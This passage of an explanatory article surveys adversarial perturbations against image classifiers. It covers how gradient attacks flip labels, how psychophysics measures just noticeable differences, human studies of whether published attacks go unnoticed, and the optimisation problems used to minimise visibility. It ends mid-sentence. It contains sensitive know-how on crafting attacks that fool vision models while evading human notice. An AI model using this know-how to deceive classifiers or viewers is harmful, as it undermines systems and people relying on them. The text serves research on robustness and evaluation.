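# Measuring and minimising how noticeable an adversarial perturbation is, from pixels to 3D pose

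## Adversarial perturbations and just noticeable differences

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output, and that its designer tries to keep too small for a person to notice. For example, changing every pixel of a photograph very slightly, each in the right direction, can make a program that used to name the object correctly label it an ostrich. Psychologists have studied how large a change must be before people detect it since the 1830s. Their unit is the just noticeable difference (JND), the size of change that observers detect at some fixed rate, often half the time. Supporting a claim that an adversarial perturbation is invisible requires knowledge of both machine learning and this psychological research, which are harder to combine than one might expect.

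### How a small change flips a classifier's answer

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. For an image, the list holds the brightness of every pixel. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels gives 784 numbers, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives 150,528, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is 1/255.

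The gradient of a score is a list with one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the score changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Anyone who has the model can compute the whole list at once, using about as much computation as it takes to run the model. They can then push the score down by moving each input number in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry.

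The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the image. Suppose such a classifier separates 3s from 7s in 28 × 28 images, with a positive score for "3" and a negative one for "7". Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and one image of a 3 scores +1.2. Darkening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.04, and brightening each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, lowers the score by 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 per pixel, or 1.568 over all 784 pixels (ignoring pixels that are already black or white). The score is now −0.368 and the classifier outputs "7", though no pixel has changed by more than 4% of the brightness range. If the signs of the changes were random, most of their effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by only about 0.056, which is 0.002 times the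 square root of 784.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If $n$ weights have average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. When they tested this on a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The test used an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see. They argued in its defence that people can still read such digits without difficulty, which is a weaker standard than not noticing the change.

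In a deep neural network the gradient varies from one input to the next, so a search usually takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) give a two-line version of this search in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. It starts at the original image, steps along the gradient of the wrong class's score, clips any pixel outside the valid range, and stops once that score reaches 0.95.

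Researchers still dispute why networks are so easy to fool in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to networks behaving too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the assumption behind that explanation. In its experiments, an image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, which had more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The attack works either way, and the size of the resulting change matters for measuring noticeability.

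### The first reports

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. Many accounts date the subject from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

Gradients came into use for this purpose in 2013, with *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper that went online four years later. The attack searches within a maximum distance of the original for the input that scores lowest for its true class. One demonstration turned a "3" into a "7" for a linear classifier, allowing a total change of 5,000 grey levels over the 784 pixels, in 500 steps of 10 levels. The main target was software that detects malicious PDF files.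 Distance there was the number of keywords added to the file, and adding between 5 and 10 was almost always enough against a linear detector. Biggio and colleagues did not set out to measure visibility, and nobody looks at a PDF's keyword counts. They held that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost.

It became the point with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with an imperceptible, non-random change that alters a network's prediction. They posed the search the other way round. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, find the change $r$ that solves

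$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of input values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They could solve this only approximately, but the altered photographs that a network wrongly classified as ostriches still had an average root-mean-square distortion of only 0.0065 across 64 examples, which is less than two grey levels out of 255.

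The same paper also shows that the size of a change does not determine its effect. On handwritten digits, a perturbation with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The effect has not gone away. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as a problem that needs a mathematical explanation, and *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) follows its spread from image classification to systems that combine several kinds of input. The perturbations can be tiny. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked a network with no special defence that named bird species correctly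 in 73.7% of photographs. Changing each colour value by at most 1/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.15%.

### Just noticeable differences and the psychometric function

Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist in Leipzig, found in experiments with lifted weights that the JND is roughly a constant fraction of the starting level:

$$\frac{\Delta I}{I} = k .$$

If $k$ is 0.02, someone who just notices 2 grams added to 100 grams will need 20 grams added to a kilogram. The same rule fits brightness fairly well: with that $k$, a patch at 50 units of light needs one more unit before the difference shows, and a patch at 200 needs four. Weber's law is an approximation. It breaks down near the limits of what a sense can register, and it does not hold for the wavelength of light, so it is no help with differences of hue. But it already makes trouble for any formula that simply adds up physical changes, since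 one and the same change may be plain on a dark surface and invisible on a bright one. (Image files soften this a little, because pixel values are not proportional to the light a screen emits.)

The word "threshold" suggests a line with detection on one side and nothing on the other. Real observers do not behave like that: they catch a given change on one trial and miss it on the next. Experimenters therefore present each size of change many times, plot the proportion of correct or "yes" answers against size, and fit an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, write it in its common form as

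$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\, F(x; \alpha, \beta) .$$

Here $x$ is the size of the change, and $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its location $\alpha$ is what people usually mean by the threshold, and $\beta$ sets its steepness. The other two parameters reflect the test more than the observer's vision. The guess rate $\gamma$ is how often observers would give such an answer with nothing to see, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is how often they miss even an obvious change because they blinked or pressed the wrong key.

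The choice of threshold point on the curve is a convention. When observers answer yes or no, the threshold is commonly the point where they answer yes half the time. When they choose between two items, they score 50% by guessing, so *Perception of saccadic reaction time* follows the usual practice and uses the point of 75% correct, midway between chance and a perfect score. A lapse rate of 2% lowers the midpoint to 74%.

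### Ways of asking

In a yes/no test, the observer sees one item and says whether it contains the change. This is quick and resembles ordinary life, but a suspicious observer will say yes more often than a relaxed one with the same eyesight. Prins and Kingdom therefore treat $\gamma$ in such a test as the false-alarm rate, which depends on how the observer decides. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets $\gamma$ to 0, which is convenient but ignores observers who report changes in unaltered pictures.

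Forced choice between two items removes most of this bias. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes the version for hearing, in which the listener hears two bursts of noise and must pick the one that contains a short silence. The silence is equally likely to be in the first or second burst, so a tendency to say yes does not improve the score. With $m$ items to choose from, $\gamma$ is $1/m$.

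A same-or-different test also presents two items, but the observer says only whether they differ. This suits changes that are hard to describe in advance. But it brings back response bias, so the experimenter has to include identical pairs to measure how often people answer "different" when the items are the same.

Studies of adversarial images test viewers in various ways. *SCOOTER* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", which also records how sure people are. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) instead asks people what the picture shows, and adds a "cannot tell" button to the ten class labels so that a lucky guess on a ruined image is not counted as recognition.

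### Why the threshold moves

A threshold is one point on a psychometric function, and that function depends on the conditions of the test. Viewing time is the clearest example. In *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, the horizontal axis of the function is the interval between a picture and the pattern that masks it, and the threshold is the interval at which observers answer 75% of trials correctly. The display matters as well. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every image to 256 × 256 screen pixels without smoothing so that all participants get the same magnification, but the apparent size of the image still depends on the screen and the viewing distance. The lapse rate partly reflects inattention, and *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows it to go as high as 10%, in part to accommodate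 elderly participants.

Two recent studies of changes of the same nominal size show how much this can matter. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people a yes-or-no question about 50 bird photographs each. People did poorly on the smallest changes, caught changes of up to 4/255 more often than not, and caught over 80% of those at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used photographs of faces and a three-choice task. Participants were right 35% of the time at 4/255, about what guessing gives, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. By the formula above, with $\gamma = 1/3$ and no lapses, 60.8% correct corresponds to real detection on about 41% of trials.

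The studies differ on how noticeable a perturbation of 8/255 is. They used different pictures and made the perturbations in different ways, and either could account for much of the gap. The procedure probably contributed too. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of clean and altered images, and each set of 50 contained the same ten photographs in five versions, one of them clean, so participants could compare versions from memory. Their 80% also includes some "yes" answers that participants would have given to a clean picture. Stating only that changes below some number are imperceptible leaves out these factors.

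### With and without the original

Tests also differ in whether the original is present, and formulas differ in whether they use it. A full-reference measure, such as the length $\|r\|_2$ in Szegedy and colleagues' problem, compares the changed input with the original and returns a distance, which is normally zero when nothing has changed. A no-reference measure scores how natural or damaged the changed input looks, without using the original.

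Human tests also differ in whether observers can compare an image with its original. In *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), observers saw each distorted image together with its original and had to pick the distorted one. In *SCOOTER*, participants rated single images and might never see the other version of the same picture. A slight shift in overall colour could be obvious side by side but go unnoticed in a single image. Whoever constructs a perturbation always has the original, so full-reference measures are the natural choice for the search, even when the eventual viewer will have nothing to compare with. It is a separate question whether "unnoticed" should refer to viewing with or without the original.

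### The observer cannot sit inside the search

Measuring noticeability is slow because it relies on human judgements. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* needed 1,500 forced choices to locate a single threshold, with 5 observers each judging 20 levels of distortion 15 times. At three seconds per choice, this would take 75 minutes in total.

A search for a perturbation needs far more than one threshold. At every step it needs a gradient, which describes how noticeability would change if each input number changed slightly. Estimating that gradient from people's answers would be impractical. Nudging each of the 784 pixels of a small digit in turn, with 50 trials per nudge, would take 39,200 answers for one step and nearly 20 million for a search of 500 steps. Even then, the answers would be too noisy to be of much use, because 50 forced choices near chance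 have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and no single-pixel nudge is likely to shift detection by that much. The psychometric function is also almost flat below the threshold, where the search has to end up, so human answers there would show hardly any slope.

Researchers therefore replace the observer with a formula that gives a distance and its gradient in a fraction of a second. The most common choices are $\|r\|_2$ and $\|r\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single input value. Tanay and colleagues, who use $\|r\|_2$, note that neither measures actual perceptual distance and that the choice between them is arbitrary in practice.

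## What it means for a change to go unnoticed

Papers on adversarial perturbations use the word "imperceptible" for at least four properties. A person comparing the altered input with the original side by side may be unable to tell them apart. Someone who sees only the altered input may not suspect anything. People may still give the picture the same label, so that a photographed dog is still plainly a dog. Or a statistical test on the file may fail to detect the change. Each property needs its own experiment, and a formula that predicts one may be useless for another.

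### Where the four properties come apart

Suppose someone rounds every pixel value in an ordinary 8-bit photograph down to the nearest even number. No value changes by more than 1 out of 255, and hardly anybody could pick out the altered copy when shown both side by side. A program can detect the change instantly, because camera files always contain some odd values. A change that passes the side-by-side comparison can still fail an automated check like this one, but it should pass the other tests, or come very close. If people cannot tell the copy from the original, the copy cannot look more suspicious than the original, and people should give both the same label, or very nearly so.

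Adding a garish patterned sticker to a photographed mug doesn't change the correct label, but people can see the sticker even without the original photo for comparison, and it changes simple statistics of the picture. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses such patches to distinguish two threat models, or sets of changes that an attacker is assumed to be allowed to make. The "perceptual" threat model contains only changes that people cannot see. The wider "unrestricted" model contains every input that people and the classifier label differently, so it includes visible stickers that fool the classifier.

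Natural recolouring often goes unnoticed when the image is seen alone. *SCOOTER* points out that a background wall looks plausible in almost any colour, whereas skin and sky do not. A change to the wall's colour is obvious only beside the original. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, rely on the same tolerance when they relight portraits to stop software from transplanting the face into other pictures. They count the difference in lighting as acceptable, although anyone with both versions could see it. Recolouring usually preserves the label, but it can change the label without arousing suspicion. Most people would call a lime recoloured yellow a lemon. A program can also detect crude recolouring from the gaps it leaves in the set of colour values that the file uses.

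A change can easily pass a narrow statistical test and still be obvious to a person. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into random order makes it unrecognisable but leaves its overall distribution of brightness unchanged, so a test of that distribution would not detect the shuffling. "Statistically undetected" therefore means little without the name of the test. For graphs and tables, which people rarely inspect by eye, a statistical test may be the only check available.

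### Two formal definitions

Laidlaw and colleagues formalise the side-by-side property. They suppose that there is a true perceptual distance $d^*(x, x')$, which gives how different two images appear to people, and a perceptibility threshold $\epsilon^*$. Two images are indistinguishable as long as

$$d^*(x, x') \le \epsilon^* .$$

The perceptual threat model for an image $x$ is then every misclassified image within that distance of it. The threshold may depend on $x$, which matters because a faint ripple that anyone would see in a clear sky can disappear in a picture of gravel. Unless the distance itself accounts for this difference, a single threshold for all pictures would either allow the visible ripple in the sky or exclude unnoticeable changes to the gravel.

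The definition does not specify what rate of detection counts as "indistinguishable", or under what viewing conditions. It always compares an image with the original. This matters because ten successive edits in the same direction, each at 0.9 of the threshold, could produce an image nine thresholds from the original, even though no observer could have told any version from the one before. A larger difficulty is that nobody can compute $d^*$. Laidlaw and colleagues substitute a distance computed inside a neural network, and they ran a human study to check it.

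*SCOOTER* instead formalises the unsuspicious picture seen alone. Let $R_H(x)$ be the rating that people give when asked how modified image $x$ looks. The altered images $x'$ are imperceptible with tolerance $\Delta$ if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\right| \le \Delta ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average and the originals $x$ come from a stated source collection. Two further conditions complete the definition of a successful attack: the most common human label must stay the same, and the classifier must get it wrong.

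The definition compares an altered picture with its source collection rather than with an idea of what "natural" images look like. ImageNet, the collection of labelled web photographs that the study uses, contains many old pictures with low resolution and odd lighting, and viewers may find some of them suspicious even when they are unaltered. An altered picture only has to look as authentic as the unaltered ones. The definition also works for cartoons or computer-generated scenes.

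The condition concerns averages, so it describes an attack as a whole and does not guarantee that the change to any one picture will go unnoticed. On a scale from −2 to +2, with real photographs averaging about 0.92 and a tolerance of 0.2, an attack could pass even if every rater called one image in fifteen definitely modified. If the other fourteen were rated like real photographs, the average would fall by only 0.195. Under the definition with $d^*$, each visibly modified image would fail individually.

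### Six attacks in front of 346 people

*SCOOTER* applies its definition to six published attacks that do not limit the size of pixel changes. Three of them alter colour. SemanticAdv shifts the picture's hue and saturation but keeps its brightness values, Natural Color Fool recolours each region with colours from a realistic distribution, and cAdv recolours regions using a program that colourises photographs. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages.

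The study collected complete answers from 346 people, recruited online and working at their own computers. Before starting, they had to pass a colour-vision test and pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). Six attention checks were mixed in. This gave 17,300 ratings each for real and altered images. Participants knew they were looking for modifications, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling past the same pictures.

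The usual significance test cannot establish that people rate altered and real images alike. If a small study finds a gap of 0.5 points between the ratings, with a standard error of 0.4, the gap is not significantly different from zero. But the data are compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 1.3, including a gap that would be plain to everyone. Testing fewer participants makes a "no significant difference" result more likely, so anyone who wants to claim invisibility has an incentive to run a smaller study.

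Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the gap lies outside some margin, here ±0.2 points. Rejecting this assumption takes two tests, one to rule out a gap above 0.2 and one to rule out a gap below −0.2. A gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03 would pass, even though it differs significantly from zero. *SCOOTER* performs the tests on a statistical model that allows for each participant having seen a different random set of pictures.

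All six attacks failed. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the classifier, the mean ratings, and two automatic substitutes for the raters, discussed below.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o | Best correlation among 15 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% | 0.46 |
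| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% | 0.17 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% | 0.10 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% | 0.14 |

Failing an equivalence test does not prove that two things differ, just as failing an ordinary test does not prove that they are alike. But here a test in the opposite direction would have been clearly significant, because the smallest gap is more than five times the margin and the p-values for the upper bound all round to 1.000.

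The ratings also show that an image can look unsuspicious on its own without looking much like the original. ACA produces what are in effect new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. Yet raters found them more authentic than the images from DiffAttack, which mostly adjusts edges in the background.

Ratings of the real photographs also varied between experiments. They averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of them, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA, where participants also took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The more convincing fakes seem to have made people doubt genuine pictures. The averages differed by up to 0.44 points, more than the margin of 0.2, which was based on how much the average rating of real images varied in simulated samples from the first three experiments. The tests remain valid because each compares images rated by the same people, but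 a rating of −0.5 may not mean the same thing in different experiments.

These failures are limited evidence about the attacks in general, because the target network takes larger changes to fool than an ordinary one. It had already been trained on adversarial images with changes of up to 4/255, and it was the most robust of its type on a public leaderboard. The researchers note that the sample pictures in the original papers look less altered than theirs. They suggest that the earlier samples may have been picked because they looked good, or that the robust target may have required cruder edits.

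They checked whether the more convincing images fooled more or fewer of four other networks, and found almost no relationship. They take this to suggest that the ratings do not depend on the choice of target. This evidence is rather indirect, because every image in that check was still made to defeat the robust network. A more direct test would be to attack an undefended network and show people the resulting images.

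A seventh study used an attack developed only on substitute networks, without using the target network. Only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled the robust network. Those 108 averaged −0.52, about 1.0 below the 0.49 average for real photographs, and this attack also failed the equivalence test.

### Can a program replace the raters?

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack. For roughly $5, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, rate the same pictures on the same scale. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. But it gave negative ratings to only 29.5% of the images from AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot, and its average rating for them was on the "real" side of zero. GPT-4o could therefore save a researcher the cost of testing an easily noticed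 attack on people, but its ratings could not support a claim that a subtle attack is invisible, because it was weakest on the images for which that claim would be plausible.

Formulas did worse at matching human ratings. The researchers computed 15 full-reference measures for every altered image and calculated each measure's rank correlation with the images' mean human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. None of the measures exceeded 0.3 for any attack except SemanticAdv, where TOPIQ reached 0.46. TOPIQ was the most consistent measure overall, but its correlation for cAdv was −0.06.

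The formulas are not necessarily the only reason these correlations are low. The 1,839 Natural Color Fool images received about 3,050 ratings, fewer than two each, and noise of that size lowers any correlation. People also gave nearly all of those images terrible ratings, which left little variation to predict. But the AdvPP images had about ten ratings each, with more variation, and the best correlation was still only 0.10. A deeper problem is that the formulas compare an image with its original, while the raters saw the image alone. A formula could therefore predict side-by-side differences very well and still fail this test.

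The Fréchet distance compares whole collections of images by measuring how far apart their features lie, and researchers often use a version of it to score generated pictures for realism. By this measure, Natural Color Fool's images were by far the closest to real photographs, although people found that attack the easiest to spot. Sample size may explain part of this mismatch. The distance tends to be larger for small sets, and the number of successful images per attack ranged from about 240 for AdvPP, which scored worst, to over 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. Comparing equal numbers of images would show how much of the ranking comes from sample size.

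### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Many papers run smaller tests and report only the percentage of altered images that people flagged. As in any yes/no test, this percentage depends partly on how readily participants say "yes", so it has to be compared with their false-alarm rate, the percentage of clean images they flagged.

Signal detection theory puts the two rates together. It assumes that each look at a picture produces an impression of how altered it seems, and that this impression varies from look to look in a bell curve. An alteration shifts the curve upwards. The observer says "modified" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

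$$d' = z(H) - z(F) .$$

$H$ is the proportion of altered images flagged, $F$ is the proportion of clean images flagged, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0. If participants flag 42% of altered images and 20% of clean ones, $z(0.42)$ is −0.20 and $z(0.20)$ is −0.84, so d-prime, $z(H) - z(F)$, is 0.64. If they flag 42% of both, d-prime is zero and they are guessing. If the model is right, moving the cut-off changes $H$ and $F$ together but does not change d-prime.

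Two papers from 2026 report both rates. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, had people sort 25 altered and 25 clean pictures. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, asked eight people whether single images were "original or modified", using 50 clean pictures and 50 from each of four attacks. Neither paper gives d-prime, but it can be calculated from their figures. The last column shows how often an observer with that d-prime would judge single images correctly if half were altered and the observer used the best cut-off.

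| Study and attack | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d-prime | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, changes up to 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| Zhao and colleagues, changes up to 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.20 | 73% |
| Shaar and colleagues, GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 | 87% |
| Shaar and colleagues, their own attack | 81.0% | 8.5% | 2.25 | 87% |
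| Shaar and colleagues, P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 | 90% |

Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of their altered images at 16/255 passed as clean, even though participants were looking for perturbations. Participants seem to have missed so many mainly because they were cautious about answering "perturbed". They gave that answer for only 22% of all pictures, although half were perturbed, and they were almost always right when they did. In the other study, participants detected DiffAttack images at nearly the same rate, 43%, but d-prime was much lower because they raised more false alarms.

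These d-prime values are rough. A false-alarm rate of 2% means an average of one false alarm for every two people, each shown 25 clean pictures. If the true rate were 4%, d-prime would fall from 1.85 to 1.55. Pooling people with different cut-offs distorts d-prime further, and Shaar and colleagues describe their study as small-scale. Still, none of the six values is close to zero.

They also give 50% as the chance level for how often an image passes as original. But an undetectable attack would pass as often as clean images do, which was 91.5% of the time. DiffAttack's 57% is above 50% but far below that rate.

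*SCOOTER* also tested DiffAttack, whose images averaged −1.39 and were easy for people to spot. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, which built its attacks on standard networks, the same method was the hardest of the four to spot. The robust target in *SCOOTER* may have forced larger changes, although the two studies also used different pictures, people and questions.

d-prime makes it possible to compare standards of invisibility as well. The usual threshold in a forced choice between two items, 75% correct, corresponds to a d-prime of 0.95. By that convention, the changes of up to 8/255 in Zhao and colleagues' study are just below threshold. *SCOOTER*'s margin is much stricter. Individual ratings in its cAdv experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 1 point, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to a d-prime of only about 0.2. An attack could satisfy the convention of psychophysics and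 still fail *SCOOTER*'s test by a wide margin.

Some user studies compare attacks with one another but do not measure detection. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, told them that half were perturbed, and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed. In fact, all 40 were perturbed, ten by each of four attacks. Participants selected 84%, 54%, 32% and 30% of the pictures from the four attacks. Because they had to select half the pictures, these figures would average 50% even if every perturbation were obvious. The results therefore rank the attacks but cannot show that any of them is hard to notice.

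Lyu and colleagues instead asked 72 participants to rate how noticeable the artefacts in an image were, from 1 to 5. Participants gave the relit portraits a 4 or 5 in 34.5% of ratings, compared with 61.1% and 74.1% for two earlier methods and 7.4% for untouched originals. Treating a 4 or 5 as a "yes" gives the relit portraits a d-prime of about 1.05. But the question favours a method that changes the lighting, because a rater who noticed unusual lighting and thought it looked natural had no reason to give a high score. The comparison with the earlier methods is also uneven, because they could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 of the range, while the pixel noise added to the relit portraits was limited to 0.02.

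### Influence without noticing

All of these tests ask people whether they see a change. Some experiments suggest that a change can affect people's choices even when they would not report seeing it, which would undermine the idea that an unnoticed perturbation fools only the machine.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, flashed pictures for less than a tenth of a second, then covered them with a masking pattern and asked people to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Perturbations designed to fool neural networks made people choose wrongly more often. The same perturbations turned upside down did not, so the effect did not come simply from degrading the picture. However, the changes went up to 32/255, which people can see if they have time to look. The experiment therefore shows that hurried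 people share some of the networks' errors, but gives weaker evidence about invisible changes.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, which might contain no cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

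This result is harder to dismiss, but it weakens the definitions less than it may seem to. Choosing correctly 52% of the time, for example, would correspond to a d-prime of 0.07, far below any conventional threshold. People can take in a little information about a change without noticing it in the ordinary sense, and a pointed question with only two answers is a good way to reveal that information. A slight lean towards "cat" also doesn't change the name people give the picture, so it still meets the condition that the most common label stays the same.

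The result means we can't conclude that a change had no effect on anybody just because nobody noticed it. Anyone who needs to show that a change has no effect, for instance in pictures that millions of people will see, has to test this separately by measuring choices. Neither $d^*$ nor a rating of how modified a picture looks was designed to test this.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether invisibility matters. They looked for realistic security problems in which an attacker would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and did not find a convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who uploads a pirated broadcast can crop it or put a frame around it, because the viewers still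 want to watch it. They separate attackers who must make indistinguishable changes from those who must only preserve the content, those who must only avoid looking suspicious, and those with no such restriction.

This seems largely right as a point about security, and it is a reason to state which property a given attacker needs. The side-by-side property is the strictest demand on a human viewer, and full-reference formulas address it most directly. Researchers may therefore adopt it because it is easy to compute, even though the viewer never has the original in most of the examples above.

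The strict version is still useful. People who perturb their own portraits to defeat face-swapping software have the original to compare against, and they will not post a version that looks worse to them. Indistinguishable changes also make for cleaner experiments on models. If a classifier assigns different labels to two pictures that people cannot tell apart, at least one label is wrong, and nobody has to argue about what the altered picture shows. That argument is unavoidable when a classifier labels a recoloured lime "lemon", because most people who look at the picture may call it a lemon too.

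## What a measure needs before it can be minimised

Researchers look for adversarial perturbations by solving one of two problems. In the minimum-distance problem, they want the smallest change that makes the model err:

$$\min_\delta D(x+\delta,\, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the model errs on } x+\delta, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ is the change, and $D$ is the measure of noticeability. Szegedy and colleagues posed their search this way, with length as $D$. In the bounded problem, researchers choose a limit $\epsilon$ and look for the worst error within it:

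$$\max_\delta \; \text{loss}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x+\delta,\, x) \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n ,$$

where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

*NCVX* (2022), which presents a general-purpose solver, calls the smallest distance at which the model makes an error the robustness radius. If the radius is 0.3, limits below 0.3 exclude every adversarial perturbation and limits above it allow at least one. Solving the minimum-distance problem once therefore shows whether any given limit allows an adversarial perturbation. For this reason, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) calls it the more general and harder problem.

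### Two pixels, and a general formula

Suppose an image has two pixels, and a linear classifier switches its answer once the changes to the pixel values sum to −1 (in arbitrary units, ignoring the valid range). If $D$ is the sum of the squared changes, it is smallest when each pixel changes by −0.5.

Now suppose the first pixel lies in gravel and the second in clear sky, so the noticeability measure weights their squared changes by 1 and 9. The best solution becomes (−0.9, −0.1), with a weighted sum of 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. The equal split would give 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5. But the better solution has a larger squared length, 0.82 against 0.50, so anyone minimising plain length would have rejected it.

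If the first weight is wrongly zero, the whole change goes to the first pixel, because changing that pixel adds nothing to the computed distance. The result, (−1, 0), scores 1.0 under the correct weights, only slightly worse than 0.90. If the second weight is wrongly zero, the result is (0, −1), which scores 9 under the correct weights. The computed distance is zero in both cases, so it does not show how much harm the mistake has done.

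The same calculation works for any number of inputs and any quadratic distance $\delta^\top M \delta$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix. The diagonal entries of $M$ are the weights, and the others allow for changes that are more or less noticeable together than separately. Let $m$ be the amount by which the right class leads, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead. A linear model then changes its answer when $g^\top\delta = -m$. At the best solution, sliding along this boundary cannot reduce the distance, so the distance's gradient, $2M\delta$, must be parallel to $g$. This makes $\delta$ a multiple of $M^{-1}g$, and the boundary condition fixes the multiple:

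$$\delta^* = -\,\frac{m\, M^{-1} g}{g^\top M^{-1} g}, \qquad D(\delta^*) = \frac{m^2}{g^\top M^{-1} g} .$$

With $m = 1$, $g = (1, 1)$ and weights 1 and 9, $M^{-1}g$ is (1, 1/9) and the formula gives (−0.9, −0.1) again. When $M$ is diagonal, each input's change is proportional to its effect on the model divided by its weight. The formula works only if $M$ has an inverse, so no weight can be zero.

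Real networks are not linear and most measures are not exactly quadratic, but over a small enough region a smooth squared distance is close to quadratic and a network is often close to linear. An algorithm can therefore apply the formula, take a step and recalculate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes DeepFool, an attack that does this for plain length, where $M$ is the identity matrix.

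### The penalty method

The condition "the model errs" is either true or false, so a gradient search cannot tell whether it is getting closer. The penalty method replaces the condition with a term that shrinks as the model approaches an error. Carlini and Wagner settled on

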